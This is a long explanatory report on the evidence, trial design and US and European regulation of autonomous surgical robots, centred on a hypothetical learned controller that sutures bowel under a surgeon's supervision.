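In the published Dutch trial, the Aletta succeeded on the first stick in 94.5% of 1,633 patients, and 0.6% of draws led to adverse events, all mild. The robot found no suitable vein in another 110 of the 1,743 people screened, and including them lowers its success rate to 88.5%. Published rates for trained staff are 93% to 97%, but staff cannot pass difficult patients to a robot, so 88.5% is arguably the fairer figure to compare with theirs. The trial had no control group, and industry funded it. The FDA based its decision on clinical data that are not yet public.

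In a Chinese study of another robot, the success rate depends on who is counted. *Clinical application of a fully automated blood collection robot* reports that the robot succeeded in 5,628 of the 5,966 people it punctured, or 94.3%. The robot had screened out another 50 people, and staff had excluded 164 because of tattoos or scars. Counting both groups as failures lowers the rate to 91.1%. The technology has still improved a good deal since the first human trial of such a device. Rutgers' paper on that trial, *First clinical trial of an automated blood drawing and testing device*, reports a success rate of 87% in 31 participants.

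Evidence from procedures inside blood vessels is much more limited. In a first-in-human study, Wu and colleagues report that a robot automatically repaired the body's main artery through a catheter. A surgeon watched from a console and set the threshold for taking over. All four operations succeeded without a major complication, but four successes are compatible with a true success rate as low as 47%, and the account does not indicate that a learned model chose the movements. A much larger trial of a heart-catheter robot, with 164 patients, achieved 97.6% clinical success, but a cardiologist steered that robot throughout.

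The distinction between assisting a surgeon and operating autonomously also applies to eye surgery. UCLA Samueli's *UCLA Research Leads to World’s First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* reports ten operations without an adverse event. The surgeon operated from a cockpit, according to the American College of Surgeons' *Fellow Performs World-First Robotic-Assisted Cataract Surgery* (2025). ESCRS's *A New Era in Cataract Surgery* describes how the system's AI identifies the tissues of the eye and helps to guide the arms. The ten operations support using AI for this kind of assistance, but not for removing a cataract autonomously. In a randomised trial of 12 people, surgeons also steered the robot that injected a drug under the retina.

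The clearest case of a learned model moving a robot on a person comes from ultrasound. Wu and colleagues include a system by Su and colleagues that scanned the thyroid autonomously, using reinforcement learning to help find the gland, and produced images close in quality to those of clinicians. The probe stayed on the skin, so a wrong movement would mean a poor image. None of these human studies involved a learned controller cutting or sewing inside the body, so the suturing team would have no close precedent to copy.

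### A first-in-human study of the suturing controller

The first study should establish whether the surgeon and the controller can complete a bowel join together without causing harm. In this example, which uses invented figures, the team recruits six adults who need a short piece of small bowel removed in a planned operation. It excludes anyone who has inflamed or scarred bowel, needs emergency surgery, has had radiotherapy to the abdomen, or takes drugs that slow healing. Before handing over to the controller, the surgeon checks that both cut edges are healthy and bleed normally, and sews the join by hand if either edge fails the check.

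In the first three patients, the controller sews five stitches on the front of the bowel and the surgeon sews the other 15. In the next three, it sews all 20. Two weeks pass between patients so that any late leaks have time to appear. An independent committee reviews each case before the next one goes ahead.

The main endpoint is serious harm within 30 days that the controller may have caused, including any leak that needs treatment. The team also records the operating time, each time the surgeon takes over, how many of the controller's stitches the surgeon leaves in place, and the result of a leak test before the surgeon closes the abdomen.

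The surgeon must take over if:

- the tracking display no longer matches the edge of the bowel;
- the needle enters more than 3 millimetres from the mark;
- the thread pulls harder than the limit from the bench tests;
- blood covers the stitch line;
- the same stitch fails twice.

The surgeon may also take over from the robot without giving a reason. The team must not set a target for keeping takeovers low, because a surgeon trying to meet it will wait too long to take over.

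The study stops at once if a takeover fails, if a tear occurs that the surgeon could not prevent, or if the controller may have caused a death. One leak pauses the study, and two end it. In six patients, this two-leak rule would end the study of a good controller, with a true leak rate of 3%, only about 1% of the time. But if the true rate were 30%, the rule would fail to end the study 42% of the time. Leak counts are too weak a safeguard in so few people, so the committee also has to watch the video of every stitch.

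The team does not change version 2.1 of the software, the camera, the needle or the thread during the trial. If it discovers a software fault, it stops recruiting until it has repeated the earlier tests on a corrected version. The supervising surgeons must already be able to sew bowel well when controlling the same robot manually, and must have passed the takeover rehearsals described earlier.

Consent needs particular care. Medical Xpress' *New guidance published to aid researchers evaluating surgical robots* (2024) lists it, along with accountability, among the new ethical problems that robots raise. Patients should be told that a computer model will move the needle, that it has only been used to sew tissue in pigs, and that six patients are too few to show how often its joins leak. They should also know that the surgeon can sew the whole join instead, who will pay for treatment if something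 goes wrong, and whether the surgeon has a financial interest in the robot. Someone other than that surgeon should ask for their consent, because people find it hard to refuse the person about to operate on them. The study also needs legal permission, which the two sections on regulation cover.

If all six patients recover, the team can extend the study to about 20 people as stage 2a, then to several hospitals as stage 2b.

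### The supervisor's limits

All of these safeguards depend on a person who is watching, reacts in time and can still suture by hand. People are not good at watching for rare events. In Norman Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, observers who watched a pointer for occasional double jumps missed more of them after the first half hour. If a controller erred once in 200 stitches, its supervisor would see ten uneventful operations for each error, which is enough to make most people look away. This problem gets worse as controllers improve, because errors become rarer.

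The surgeon's reaction time limits how quickly an error can be stopped. If the needle moves at 5 millimetres per second and the surgeon needs one second to notice an error and press the pedal, the needle travels another 5 millimetres. That may be enough to catch the opposite wall and sew the bowel shut at that point. The team can slow the needle to 1 millimetre per second near tissue, but this makes the operation longer. It can also have the controller pause before each entry until the surgeon approves. This gives the surgeon time to think, but after a hundred good stitches the surgeon may start approving by reflex.

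Automatic limits have to handle events that happen too fast for a person to respond. One supervisor may oversee up to three Alettas at once, which is defensible partly because the needle detaches by itself if the patient moves too much. Suturing bowel has no such simple safe state, because if the arm freezes with the needle in the bowel wall, the patient's next breath pulls the bowel against the needle. The suturing robot would need to let the needle follow the tissue until the surgeon had control, and the team would have to test that response as thoroughly as the stitching.

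Skill is the slowest of the three to fail. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń and colleagues, 2025) studied experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. In examinations without AI, the doctors found a precancerous growth in 28.4% of patients before its introduction and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so changes in patients or workload may explain part of the drop. But a surgeon who sews only when the controller fails will have to sew the hardest joins with little practice. Hospitals could require supervisors to sew a minimum number of ordinary joins by hand each year.

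### The comparative trial

A stage 3 trial must test whether patients do at least as well with the controller as without it. The fairest comparison is with the same surgeon sewing through the same robot, because only the controller differs. If the hospitals normally staple the bowel, the trial also needs a stapled group, because otherwise they could not use the result to decide whether to change their practice.

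Surgeons should finish learning to supervise the robot before the trial includes their patients. For example, if each surgeon supervises 15 joins during stage 2b and takeovers level off after the tenth, the trial can admit surgeons once they have supervised 15. It should still record the order of each surgeon's cases, in case the surgeons keep improving.

Patients are randomly assigned during the operation, after the surgeon has removed the diseased piece and confirmed that the edges are suitable. If assignment took place earlier, surgeons might find more reasons to exclude patients assigned to the controller. Patients stay in their assigned group even if the surgeon takes over at the second stitch, because a hospital that buys a robot will also have patients whose robot fails. The hip trial's dislocation rate of 11 in 61 excludes 13 such patients.

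The surgeon will know whether the robot sewed the join, but the patient will be asleep during the operation and need not know until the trial ends. The staff who diagnose leaks should not know either, because a doctor who distrusts the robot may order more scans and so find more leaks. The method therefore has to go in a sealed part of the record, which staff can open in an emergency.

Patients care about leaks, further operations, pain, how soon they can eat, and how many of the next 90 days they spend alive and at home, so a trial should measure these as well as the even stitch spacing that matters to engineers. The team should also check for narrowing of the bowel after a year. If the controller is expected to do no better than a surgeon on any of these outcomes, its makers have to name in advance some other benefit, such as a shorter operation, and measure that too.

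Leaks are rare, which makes the trial large. Suppose 4% of joins leak with either method, and the team wants to rule out an increase of 3 percentage points or more. With *p* for the leak rate and *d* for the largest acceptable increase, the number of patients in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × 2*p*(1 − *p*) / *d*² = 7.84 × 0.0768 / 0.0009 ≈ 670.

The 1.96 gives a controller that is worse by the full margin at most a 2.5% chance of passing, and the 0.84 gives an equally good controller an 80% chance. The trial therefore needs about 1,340 patients, more than seven times as many as the water-jet trial. A margin of 5 points would reduce the total to about 480, but few patients would accept a leak rate of 9% instead of 4%.

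### Autonomous stroke treatment

In August 2026, the Advanced Research Projects Agency for Health (ARPA-H), a US government agency, awarded contracts to seven teams for robots that can carry out part or all of an operation independently. This is the largest new public programme in the field, and it aims well beyond a supervised step. ARPA-H has committed up to $175.3 million over five years, and each team must meet its milestones to receive its funding. IO+'s *Philips wins up to $33.7M US grant for robotic stroke care* (2026) puts one team's share at up to $33.7 million, about a fifth of the total.

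The programme exists because there are too few specialists. ARPA-H's *Autonomous Interventions and Robotics* states that only 12% of the 335,000 Americans eligible for a thrombectomy each year receive one, and that more than half the population lives over an hour from a hospital that offers the procedure.

Four teams are building robots that reach the brain through the blood vessels. Siemens Healthineers combines physics-based navigation with reinforcement learning, and Philips trains its steerable catheter by imitation. Magnendo uses a magnet outside the body to pull a guidewire along, and the University of California, San Diego, is developing a soft robot that grows forward through the vessel. A fifth team, at the software company Kitware, is building a simulator for testing all four and will make its data and software public. The other two teams work on microrobots. Stanford's is a magnetic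 spiral that breaks up and removes clots, and Berkeley's is a crawling robot, about the size of a small pen cap, that takes tissue samples and relieves pressure in the brain.

After 24 months, the teams must demonstrate autonomous capabilities on a bench or in a biological model. After 60 months, they must demonstrate complete autonomous operations in realistic models, animals or human cadavers, as Endovascular Today's *ARPA-H Funding Will Support Teams to Advance Robotics Stroke Interventions* (2026) also reports. Neither milestone requires testing in patients, so a team could meet both by 2031 and still be at IDEAL stage 0, with every step from silent running to a randomised trial still to do.

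The programme's aim also makes supervision harder. The suturing controller works beside a surgeon who can finish the join, but these robots are meant for hospitals that have nobody trained to perform a thrombectomy. If a robot stops with a catheter in a brain artery, a specialist has to take over remotely, or the robot has to withdraw safely by itself. The first trials in people could take place in specialist centres, with an expert at the table ready to take over. Before the robots move to smaller hospitals, the teams would have to show that patients are still safe without an expert in the room.

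## United States: permission to test, routes to market and later changes

The makers of the suturing controller need approval from an ethics committee and from FDA before they can operate on the first of their six patients. They need a further decision from FDA to sell the controller. The robot's existing authorisation covers neither step, because it applies to arms that follow a surgeon's hands, and the controller is a new function. FDA considers the intended use, the risk to patients and the evidence in these decisions, and does not use readiness levels.

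| Step | When it applies | The suturing controller (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Early meeting with FDA | Optional, before an application | Before the pig study, and again before the first patient |
| Significant-risk decision | Before a study in people | Significant once the controller moves the needle |
| IDE and ethics approval | Both for a significant-risk study; ethics approval alone for most others | Both, before the first patient |
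| Early feasibility study | While the design may still change | Six adults |
| Pivotal study | Once the design is settled | Several hospitals, with surgeons' joins for comparison |
| 510(k), De Novo or premarket approval | Before sale | Probably De Novo |

### Permission to test

A maker can begin with a Pre-Submission, in which it sends FDA its test plans and a list of questions and receives written feedback, a meeting or both. FDA has agreed with industry on how quickly it should reply, according to *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (2023). In its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), FDA encourages such contact when a device uses new technology or its maker plans a new way to validate it.

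FDA can give more useful answers to narrow questions. A team that asks "What tests do we need?" is likely to get a list of guidance documents. The suturing team could instead ask, "Will eight pigs observed for four weeks, with 300 joins in removed bowel, support a first study in six adults?" It should ask this before the pig study, because if it learned afterwards that FDA wanted a longer follow-up, it would have to operate on more pigs.

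Next, the sponsor (the company or researcher who starts the study) decides whether the device poses a significant risk. Under 21 CFR part 812, the US regulation on investigational devices, a significant-risk device is one that could seriously harm a participant. These are typically implants, devices that support life and devices that are important in treating disease. The ethics committee, which US law calls an institutional review board, reviews the sponsor's decision and can reject a finding that the risk is not significant, but FDA makes the final decision.

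A controller that sews bowel poses a significant risk, because a leak can kill the patient. Silent running, in which the controller only computes stitches while the surgeon sews, is harder to classify. If the software runs on a separate computer that receives a copy of the camera image, it can hardly hurt anyone, so the sponsor could reasonably call the study low-risk. But a crash might freeze the arms during an operation if the software shares the robot's own computer.

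To use an unauthorised device in a significant-risk study, the sponsor applies for an investigational device exemption (IDE). The application includes the protocol, a risk analysis, the consent form and a report of all earlier tests. FDA has 30 days to approve it, approve it with conditions or refuse it. The ethics committee must also approve the study.

The report of earlier tests must include unfavourable results. A team that labels six failures "set-up runs" and omits them would break the rules and mislead a readiness panel. The sponsor must also state whether its laboratory and animal studies followed good laboratory practice, and explain why any did not.

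Even after a surgical robot goes on sale, researchers need an IDE for any clinical study of whether it is safe and effective for an unapproved use, according to FDA's *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*. This includes studies that collect data through a patient registry.

An early feasibility study is a small study under an IDE, usually of a device whose design may still change. FDA generally expects fewer than ten patients at first. It may let the sponsor postpone some bench or animal tests that would reveal little at this stage, if the sponsor justifies the delay and protects the patients in other ways. The six-patient study fits this description, although the device's makers have chosen to freeze version 2.1.

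During such a study, a sponsor can make small developmental changes to the device and notify FDA within five working days. A significant change in the design or the basic principles of operation needs approval first. A retrained model doesn't clearly belong to either group, because its design is the same but every stitch may land in a slightly different place. The makers should settle this with FDA before the study begins, so that the protocol can state what happens if they have to correct the software.

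The pivotal study provides the main evidence for the marketing application. It might be smaller than the comparative trial described in the previous section, because FDA has to decide whether there is reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, and the agency can require more data after the device goes on sale.

### Three routes to market

US law sorts devices into three classes by how much regulation they need. Most surgical robots are in class II, where a device must meet "special controls" written for its type. Class III is for devices whose risks such controls cannot manage.

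A maker that files a 510(k) must show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The two must have the same intended use, and any difference in technology must not raise different questions of safety and effectiveness. FDA confirms in its 2025 draft that a device with AI can be equivalent to one without it if it meets these conditions.

The suturing team would probably not succeed in naming its own robot as the predicate on the grounds that surgeons already sew bowel with it. FDA had to ask whether the existing robot's arms follow the surgeon's hands accurately and without delay. With the controller, it also has to ask what happens when the model mistakes a fold of bowel for the cut edge, and whether the surgeon notices in time. A learned filter that only removed the tremor from a surgeon's hand movements would raise fewer new questions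 and might well qualify for a 510(k).

A De Novo request is for a new type of device that has no predicate but whose risks FDA can manage with general and special controls. This is the most likely route for the suturing controller. If FDA granted the request, it would write special controls for supervised suturing controllers as a type. A competitor could then file a 510(k) with this controller as its predicate and rely on much of the first maker's work.

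Johnson & Johnson's Ottava, a robot built into the operating table, received a De Novo authorisation in July 2026 (Reuters, *Johnson & Johnson’s robotic surgery device gets US marketing authorization*, 2026). It is authorised for operations including removal of part of the small bowel (Teleborsa, *Johnson & Johnson ottiene approvazione della FDA per robot chirurgico*), while a US trial of its use for groin hernias is still under way. A surgeon controls Ottava from a console, so a controller that sewed the bowel by itself would be a new function for this robot too.

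Class III devices go through premarket approval. The maker must prove that its device is safe and effective with evidence from that device, usually from clinical trials, and cannot rely on a predicate. FDA might require this route for the suturing controller if it doubted that a surgeon could reliably stop it. On its page about surgical robots, FDA says that such a device "is not actually a robot" because it cannot operate without direct human control. That control is probably one reason machines that cut bowel can be in class II. FDA could therefore use the results of the takeover tests to decide the controller's class as well as to judge its safety.

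### What FDA required of the MIRA robot

Innolitics' *MIRA Surgical System* reproduces FDA's order of 23 February 2024 for a miniature robot made by Virtual Incision. The robot attaches to the operating table, and the surgeon uses its small arms inside the abdomen to free the colon before removing part of it. Although the robot has no learned controller, the order is the best guide to what FDA might ask of the suturing team, because it covers bowel surgery and lists every special control.

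| Area | FDA's conditions for MIRA | A likely equivalent for the suturing controller |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | Results in people who represent the intended patients and their diseases, with the number of conversions to open surgery and the severity, cause and outcome of any harm from the device | Takeovers, tears and leaks, reported separately for each disease |
| Live animals | All surgical tasks in the intended use, with early and late examination of the organs and nearby tissue | Complete 20-stitch joins, some examined on the day and others after healing |
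| Bench | Accuracy of movement, reliability of instruments, heat damage to tissue, reach, and use with compatible devices | Stitch position and thread tension on moving bowel, with each permitted camera |
| Users | Tests of whether people can use the controls safely, and a training programme | Takeover tests with surgeons who did not build the controller |
| Software | Verification, validation and hazard analysis | The same, for a named version of the model |

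Under the animal condition, FDA wanted all the relevant surgical tasks tested, so a pig study with five good stitches would not support a claim about 20. It also wanted tissue examined under the microscope for both acute and chronic effects, so acute operations alone would not be enough. The special controls set no number of animals or patients, so the suturing team cannot take its sample size from them.

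The authorisation covers only the freeing of the colon in adults who are at least 5 feet tall and weigh at least 100 pounds. The label must summarise the clinical results and state that FDA has not evaluated the robot for cancer outcomes. Virtual Incision may sell the robot only to hospitals that run its training programme and make sure that every user has completed it.

FDA also ordered a post-market study because the first study had included few African American patients, Asian patients and people with "irritable bowel disease". The last term probably means inflammatory bowel disease, since surgeons do not normally remove the colon for irritable bowel syndrome. The study must show that the robot performs no worse in these patients than it did before authorisation. It had to enrol its first patient within 12 months of FDA approving the protocol, half its patients within 36 months and all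 of them within 48.

If FDA approved the protocol on schedule, the last patient would join in about April 2028, four years after the robot went on the market. The suturing team could expect a similar order for any patients it had left out. Its wait for a decision could also exceed the 120 days the law gives FDA to decide on a De Novo request. MIRA's authorisation came 318 days after FDA received the request.

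### The 2026 draft guidance on surgical robots

In September 2026, FDA published a draft guidance on what makers of robotically assisted surgical devices should submit before sale. It appears to be the agency's first on the subject, according to *FDA Moves into Oversight for Current, Future Robotic Surgical Systems* (2026), an article by the insurer Medmarc. Kelly's *FDA issues draft guidance for surgical robots* (2026) reports that the 50-page document covers system stability, the delay between command and movement, control of the instruments' position, and the surgeon's view. The draft also includes recommendations on software, wireless links, cybersecurity, sterilisation, clinical data, labelling and training.

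FDA limited the draft to software-controlled, teleoperated systems that a qualified practitioner directly controls or supervises. It left out autonomous robots, robotic catheters, and remote teleoperation, in which the surgeon's console is outside the operating room. FDA said some of the recommendations may still be relevant to autonomous and remote systems.

The suturing controller could fall on either side of this line. The surgeon supervises it throughout, which would put it within the draft guidance, but it moves the needle without being steered, which could make it autonomous. The team can use the draft for the arms, the camera and the delay in the system, and should ask FDA in a Pre-Submission how to treat the controller. If FDA considers it autonomous, the team will have no specific guidance to follow, because none exists yet for such robots.

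RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, reported in *Key groups ask FDA for limits, flexibility in robotic surgery device guidance* that industry and patient groups asked FDA to limit the cybersecurity requirements, bring the draft into line with other guidance and address questions about animal testing and simulation. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade association, wanted the guidance to be more risk-based and less prescriptive, Targeted News Service reported. In a letter that Targeted News Service listed on 4 December, the Cure Coalition asked FDA to define standards for validating non-animal tests and for judging when they are equivalent to animal tests.

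The two requests partly conflict, since a standard for equivalence would make the guidance more prescriptive on that point. The standard would still be useful, because a team that replaces a pig study with a bench model currently cannot know whether FDA will accept the result until it asks. One possible standard would test the bench model using controllers with known faults, such as one that pulls the thread too tight and another that loses track of the tissue edge when blood covers it. An acceptable model would have to reveal both faults as reliably as a pig study would. Bowel removed from the body could meet this standard for faults involving blood but not for late leaks, so a team could replace only part of the animal study.

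FDA held a public workshop on autonomous and remotely teleoperated robots on 2 and 3 December 2026. In *Evaluating Benefit-Risk in Robotic Medical Devices with Autonomous or Remote Teleoperation Capabilities* (2026), FDA invited manufacturers, healthcare providers, patients and the public to describe their experience with such robots. The planned topics included terminology, technical questions, likely benefits and risks, and future policy. Terminology matters because a definition of "autonomous" would settle whether the draft guidance covers a supervised controller. A workshop does not make rules, so for now FDA will have to judge each such robot individually.

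### Rules for the AI component

The January 2025 draft on AI covers any medical device with a function that depends on an AI model. It applies to all three marketing routes, and FDA notes that some of the draft's recommendations may also apply to IDE applications. It has sections on the device description, the user interface and label, risk, data, model development, validation, monitoring after sale, cybersecurity and the public summary.

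For the suturing controller, the data section would describe whose operations were recorded, at which hospitals and with which cameras. The user interface section would show how the surgeon can tell that the tracking model has lost track of the edge. The validation section would give results for patients whose data was not used in training, with separate figures for groups such as older or heavier patients. FDA also includes an example of a model card, a short public description similar to Lavin and colleagues' readiness card.

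None of this is binding, and the document is still a draft. Finalising it was a second-tier priority for FDA in fiscal 2026, according to MedTech Dive. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that FDA has moved it to the top tier for fiscal 2027, which began in October 2026, together with the guidance on surgical robots. AdvaMed supports finalising the document but has criticised the draft as "one-size-fits-all" (RAPS, 2025). The criticism has some merit for robots, because a model that moves a needle needs evidence about forces and takeovers that would not apply to a model that reads scans.

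US agencies now write "Super Intelligence" (SI) instead of "Artificial Intelligence" (AI) under an executive order from September 2026. FDA says both terms may appear during the transition, so a search for these documents may need both "SI" and "AI". The terms mean the same thing, and an "SI-enabled device" is not necessarily more capable than an AI-enabled one.

### Changing the model after authorisation

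Suppose FDA has authorised version 2.1 of the controller and the makers retrain it to produce version 2.2. Under the rules for 510(k) devices, which also apply after a De Novo authorisation, they need a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, or if it greatly alters the intended use. For smaller changes, they only need to document the change in their own files. Retraining could alter every stitch, so a maker that retrained its model four times a year would usually need to file four new submissions.

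The system of device classes was designed for products with fixed functions, as SAGES, the US society of gastrointestinal surgeons, explains in its 2025 white paper. In 2022, Congress added predetermined change control plans to the law to allow for later changes. A plan describes the changes, sets out a protocol for making and testing them, and assesses their benefits and risks. FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and if the maker follows it, it can release the new version without another submission.

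An allowed change for the suturing controller might read as follows (the figures are invented): "The maker may retrain the controller on up to 500 further recordings of adults with uninflamed small bowel, so that surgeons redo fewer stitches. The camera, needle, thread, speed limits and takeover functions stay the same. The maker may release a new version only if it completes one join without a tear in bowel from each of 59 pigs, places stitches at least as accurately as the version on sale, and passes every takeover test."

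The plan would not allow the makers to extend the controller to patients with Crohn's disease. That would widen the intended use to tissue on which nobody has tested the controller, so they would need new clinical evidence and a new submission. A version that chose the stitch line itself would also need a new submission, even if its intended patients were the same, because the surgeon would approve the line instead of marking it. That raises new questions about how well surgeons check a line they did not choose.

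The testing protocol also has to limit how often the maker can try. A version that tears the bowel in 5% of joins gets through 59 joins without a tear about 4.8% of the time (0.95⁵⁹). If the maker trains ten such versions and tests each of them, the chance that at least one passes is

1 − (1 − 0.048)¹⁰ ≈ 0.39.

To keep the total risk below 5%, the plan could require each of the ten to complete 104 joins without a tear, since 0.95¹⁰⁴ is just under 0.005. Each test also needs fresh bowel.

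With a plan, the makers can skip a submission but must do all the same testing. Lavin and colleagues' switchback rule still applies to version 2.2, even though the product is legally on sale throughout.

### The discussion paper on generative AI

On 18 August 2026, FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which produces new text, images or other output, often in response to open-ended requests. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a framework whose two axes are how independently the device acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause. These resemble the influence and consequence that FDA uses to rate the risk of a simulation.

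A controller that turns images into needle movements may not count as generative AI in this sense. A robot with a language layer, such as the one Kim and colleagues tested on gallbladders, comes closer. The framework is useful for both. A suturing controller that only displays the next stitch acts less independently than one that sews, but a badly placed stitch does the same harm in either case.

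FDA is considering an approach to evidence before sale that is modelled on how hospitals assess doctors. A device would first undergo standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and safe behaviour. It would then need clinical confirmation, which could be a test on past patients' data, a silent run during normal care, or a prospective study. The tests would also check whether devices that plan and carry out several steps by themselves do so safely.

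FDA also asks whether it could accept more uncertainty before sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. This is reasonable for software whose mistakes a doctor can catch, but less so for the suturing controller. Suppose surgeons' joins leak in 4% of patients and the controller's in 7%. A monitoring programme with a 5% risk of a false alarm would need about 320 joins to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. By then, around ten more patients would have had leaks than if surgeons had made the joins.

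A device that depends on another company's model poses a problem when that company updates the model. FDA suggests that the model's developer could file confidential information with the agency, which device makers could then refer to in their own submissions. A robot maker can avoid most of the problem by keeping a frozen copy of the model on the robot.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) supports the framework's two axes but warns that poor calibration could delay useful products or discourage investment. FDA's paper changes no policy, and the agency left open whether it would need new legal powers to carry out the paper's ideas. Draft guidance on generative AI is among the agency's top priorities for fiscal 2027.

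### Authorisation, level 9 and benefit

Very few authorised robots have much autonomy. Lee and colleagues identified 49 surgical robots that FDA cleared from 2015 to 2023. On their scale, 42 (86%) were at autonomy level 1 and three (6%) at level 3, leaving four at level 2. FDA recognised only two of the 49 as using machine learning, although makers of other robots also advertised it. Most of the 49 came through the 510(k) route.

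The total has grown since. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise* puts the number of robotic systems with marketing authorisation at more than 50, but does not break it down by autonomy. The figure may use a different definition of a robot, so it does not show how many FDA has added since 2023. MIRA and Ottava both came after the survey and would probably be at autonomy level 1, since a surgeon controls their movements.

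None of these authorisations proves that patients do better with a robot. A 510(k) shows that a device is about as safe and effective as its predicate, which may have entered the market by comparison with an older device. FDA says it cleared robots for operations such as removing the womb, prostate or colon based on 30 days of follow-up. That is long enough to detect most bleeding, infections and leaks, but not to find out whether a cancer returns or whether a surgical join narrows after a year.

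Robotic mastectomy shows how this can lead to a dispute over whether evidence should come before or after authorisation. In December 2025, FDA cleared the single-port da Vinci SP robot for nipple-sparing mastectomy. FDA's page on surgical robots is out of date and still describes little evidence and no authorisation for robotic mastectomy. After the clearance, a patient-safety group petitioned FDA to withdraw that use until long-term cancer data exist (congress.wiki, *Request that the FDA Immediately Rescind or Amend 510(k) Clearance K252675*, 2026). The petition does not show that the operation is unsafe.

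Reaching level 9 on a scale based on sale and routine use therefore does not prove that a device benefits patients either. If FDA authorised the suturing controller after a study with 30 days of follow-up, a hospital could conclude that the controller was legal to use and had met FDA's conditions, but not that patients would have fewer leaks or recover sooner.

### Reports after sale

Manufacturers must report deaths and serious injuries that their device may have caused, normally within 30 days. They must also report malfunctions that would be likely to cause such harm if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, but they can choose whether to report malfunctions. All reporting is voluntary for individual doctors and patients.

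According to the FDA, most reports about surgical robots concern malfunctions, such as broken parts, mechanical faults and image problems, and generally no one was hurt. The agency has also received reports of injuries and deaths. It cautions that reports can be duplicated, incomplete or wrong, and that it is often impossible to tell from a report alone whether the device caused the event.

A learned controller makes malfunctions harder to recognise. A snapped cable is obvious, but if a model places a stitch 4 millimetres from its mark, the surgeon may redo it and think no more about it. The regulation defines a malfunction as a failure to meet performance specifications or to perform as intended, so the makers should specify how far a stitch may be from its mark. A stitch beyond that limit is then a malfunction even if the patient is unharmed, and the makers have to judge whether the same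 malfunction could cause a serious injury if it happened again.

FDA also cannot calculate a rate from reports, because it does not know how many operations went well. Twelve reported tears would be alarming after 400 joins but much less so after 40,000. Without a count of joins for each software version, FDA could miss a fault that began with version 2.2 among thousands of good results from version 2.1. The robot can automatically log every join, takeover and redone stitch, along with the software version. MIRA's maker already has to send FDA a yearly summary of complaints and adverse events, with a list of changes that did not need a new submission. If FDA set the same condition for the suturing controller, the makers could add those logs to the summary, and FDA could compare the rate of takeovers before and after each retraining.

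## Europe, the United Kingdom and China: trials, certification and AI rules

An FDA authorisation does not allow the makers of the suturing controller to sell it in Europe, Britain or China, or to test it on patients there. In the European Union (EU), national authorities decide on trials and independent organisations certify the product. Great Britain has kept a similar division since leaving the EU. In China, a single national agency registers all high-risk devices.

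### Class and first trial in the EU

The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR), which has applied since May 2021, sorts devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, in order of increasing risk. Teleoperated surgical robots are usually in class IIb. Software that drives a device takes that device's class, so the suturing controller would start in IIb too.

Another rule could move it to class III. That rule covers active therapeutic devices, such as closed-loop systems, whose built-in diagnostic function largely determines how they treat the patient. The controller is a closed loop in the engineering sense, because each image determines its next movement. Its makers could argue that finding the edge of the bowel is not a diagnosis. That argument would be much weaker for a later version that judged from the tissue's colour whether the edge was healthy enough to sew.

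If a device were in class III, its makers would have to run a clinical investigation, with few exceptions. They could ask an EU expert panel to comment on their clinical plans beforehand. The influence of these panels was on the agenda of the Society of Robotic Surgery's *Medical Device Regulation* (2026) session in July.

For the six-patient study described earlier, the sponsor applies to the authority of each country where it wants to run the study. As in the United States, the existing robot's authorisation does not cover the new function. The application includes the protocol, the results of bench and animal tests, proof of insurance, and a signed statement that the device meets the MDR's safety requirements in every respect except those the study will examine. If the study examines only stitching, for example, the stop pedal must already have been tested.

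The authority has ten days to check that the application is complete and 45 more to decide, plus 20 if it consults experts. A negative opinion from an ethics committee blocks the study. Silent running might qualify for a quicker procedure for studies of non-invasive devices in class IIa or IIb. Under this procedure, a study can start as soon as the authority confirms that the application is complete, unless the ethics committee objects.

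If the team retrains the model during the study, the new version will almost certainly count as a substantial modification, because it could affect patients' safety or the reliability of the results. The sponsor must then notify the authority and wait at least 38 days before using the new version on a patient. If operations are two weeks apart, one retraining would delay the study by more than two operations.

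### Clinical evaluation, certification and follow-up

Before sale, the makers write a clinical evaluation, which weighs all the clinical data for and against the device. They may use data from an equivalent device only if its technical, biological and clinical characteristics are similar. The technical comparison includes the software algorithms, so data from thousands of joins that surgeons have sewn with the same robot support the arms and the needle but not the controller, which needs its own trials.

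A notified body, an organisation that a national authority has designated to check devices, then assesses the product. The maker chooses and pays the notified body. According to MedTech Dive, a shortage of these bodies was an early concern about the MDR, and 51 had been designated by October 2025. The notified body audits the maker's quality system and reviews the technical file, including the risk analysis, test reports and clinical evaluation. In class IIb, it may review one representative device from a group of similar ones, but it reviews every class III device.

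If the assessment succeeds, the notified body issues a certificate that lasts up to five years. The maker signs a declaration of conformity, puts the CE mark on the product and can then sell it throughout the EU. Since May 2026, makers have also had to register new devices in the EU's database, EUDAMED.

A new function on an established robot needs its own clearance in Europe too. Nordqvist (2026), in *Surgical robots are gaining autonomy, but surgeons still run the operating room*, reports that Intuitive announced European clearance for the da Vinci 5's force-feedback instruments in September 2026. The instruments let the surgeon feel pushing and pulling through the console, but the surgeon still makes every movement. The suturing controller would need far more evidence than these instruments because it makes the movements itself.

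After sale, the maker collects data under a written plan and, for a device in class IIb or III, updates a safety report every year. The maker must report a serious incident within 15 days, or within 10 if a patient has died or unexpectedly become seriously worse. It must also continue the clinical follow-up, which for the controller should include the one-year check for narrowing.

The maker must tell the notified body about planned changes that could affect safety or performance, and get its approval before releasing them. Version 2.2 would normally need this approval. The MDR has no equivalent of the American change control plan.

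### What the AI Act adds

The MDR requires software to be reliable and to give repeatable results, but it does not mention training data. The AI Act, a 2024 law on AI in all sectors, partly fills this gap. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, if the device rules require an outside body to assess it.

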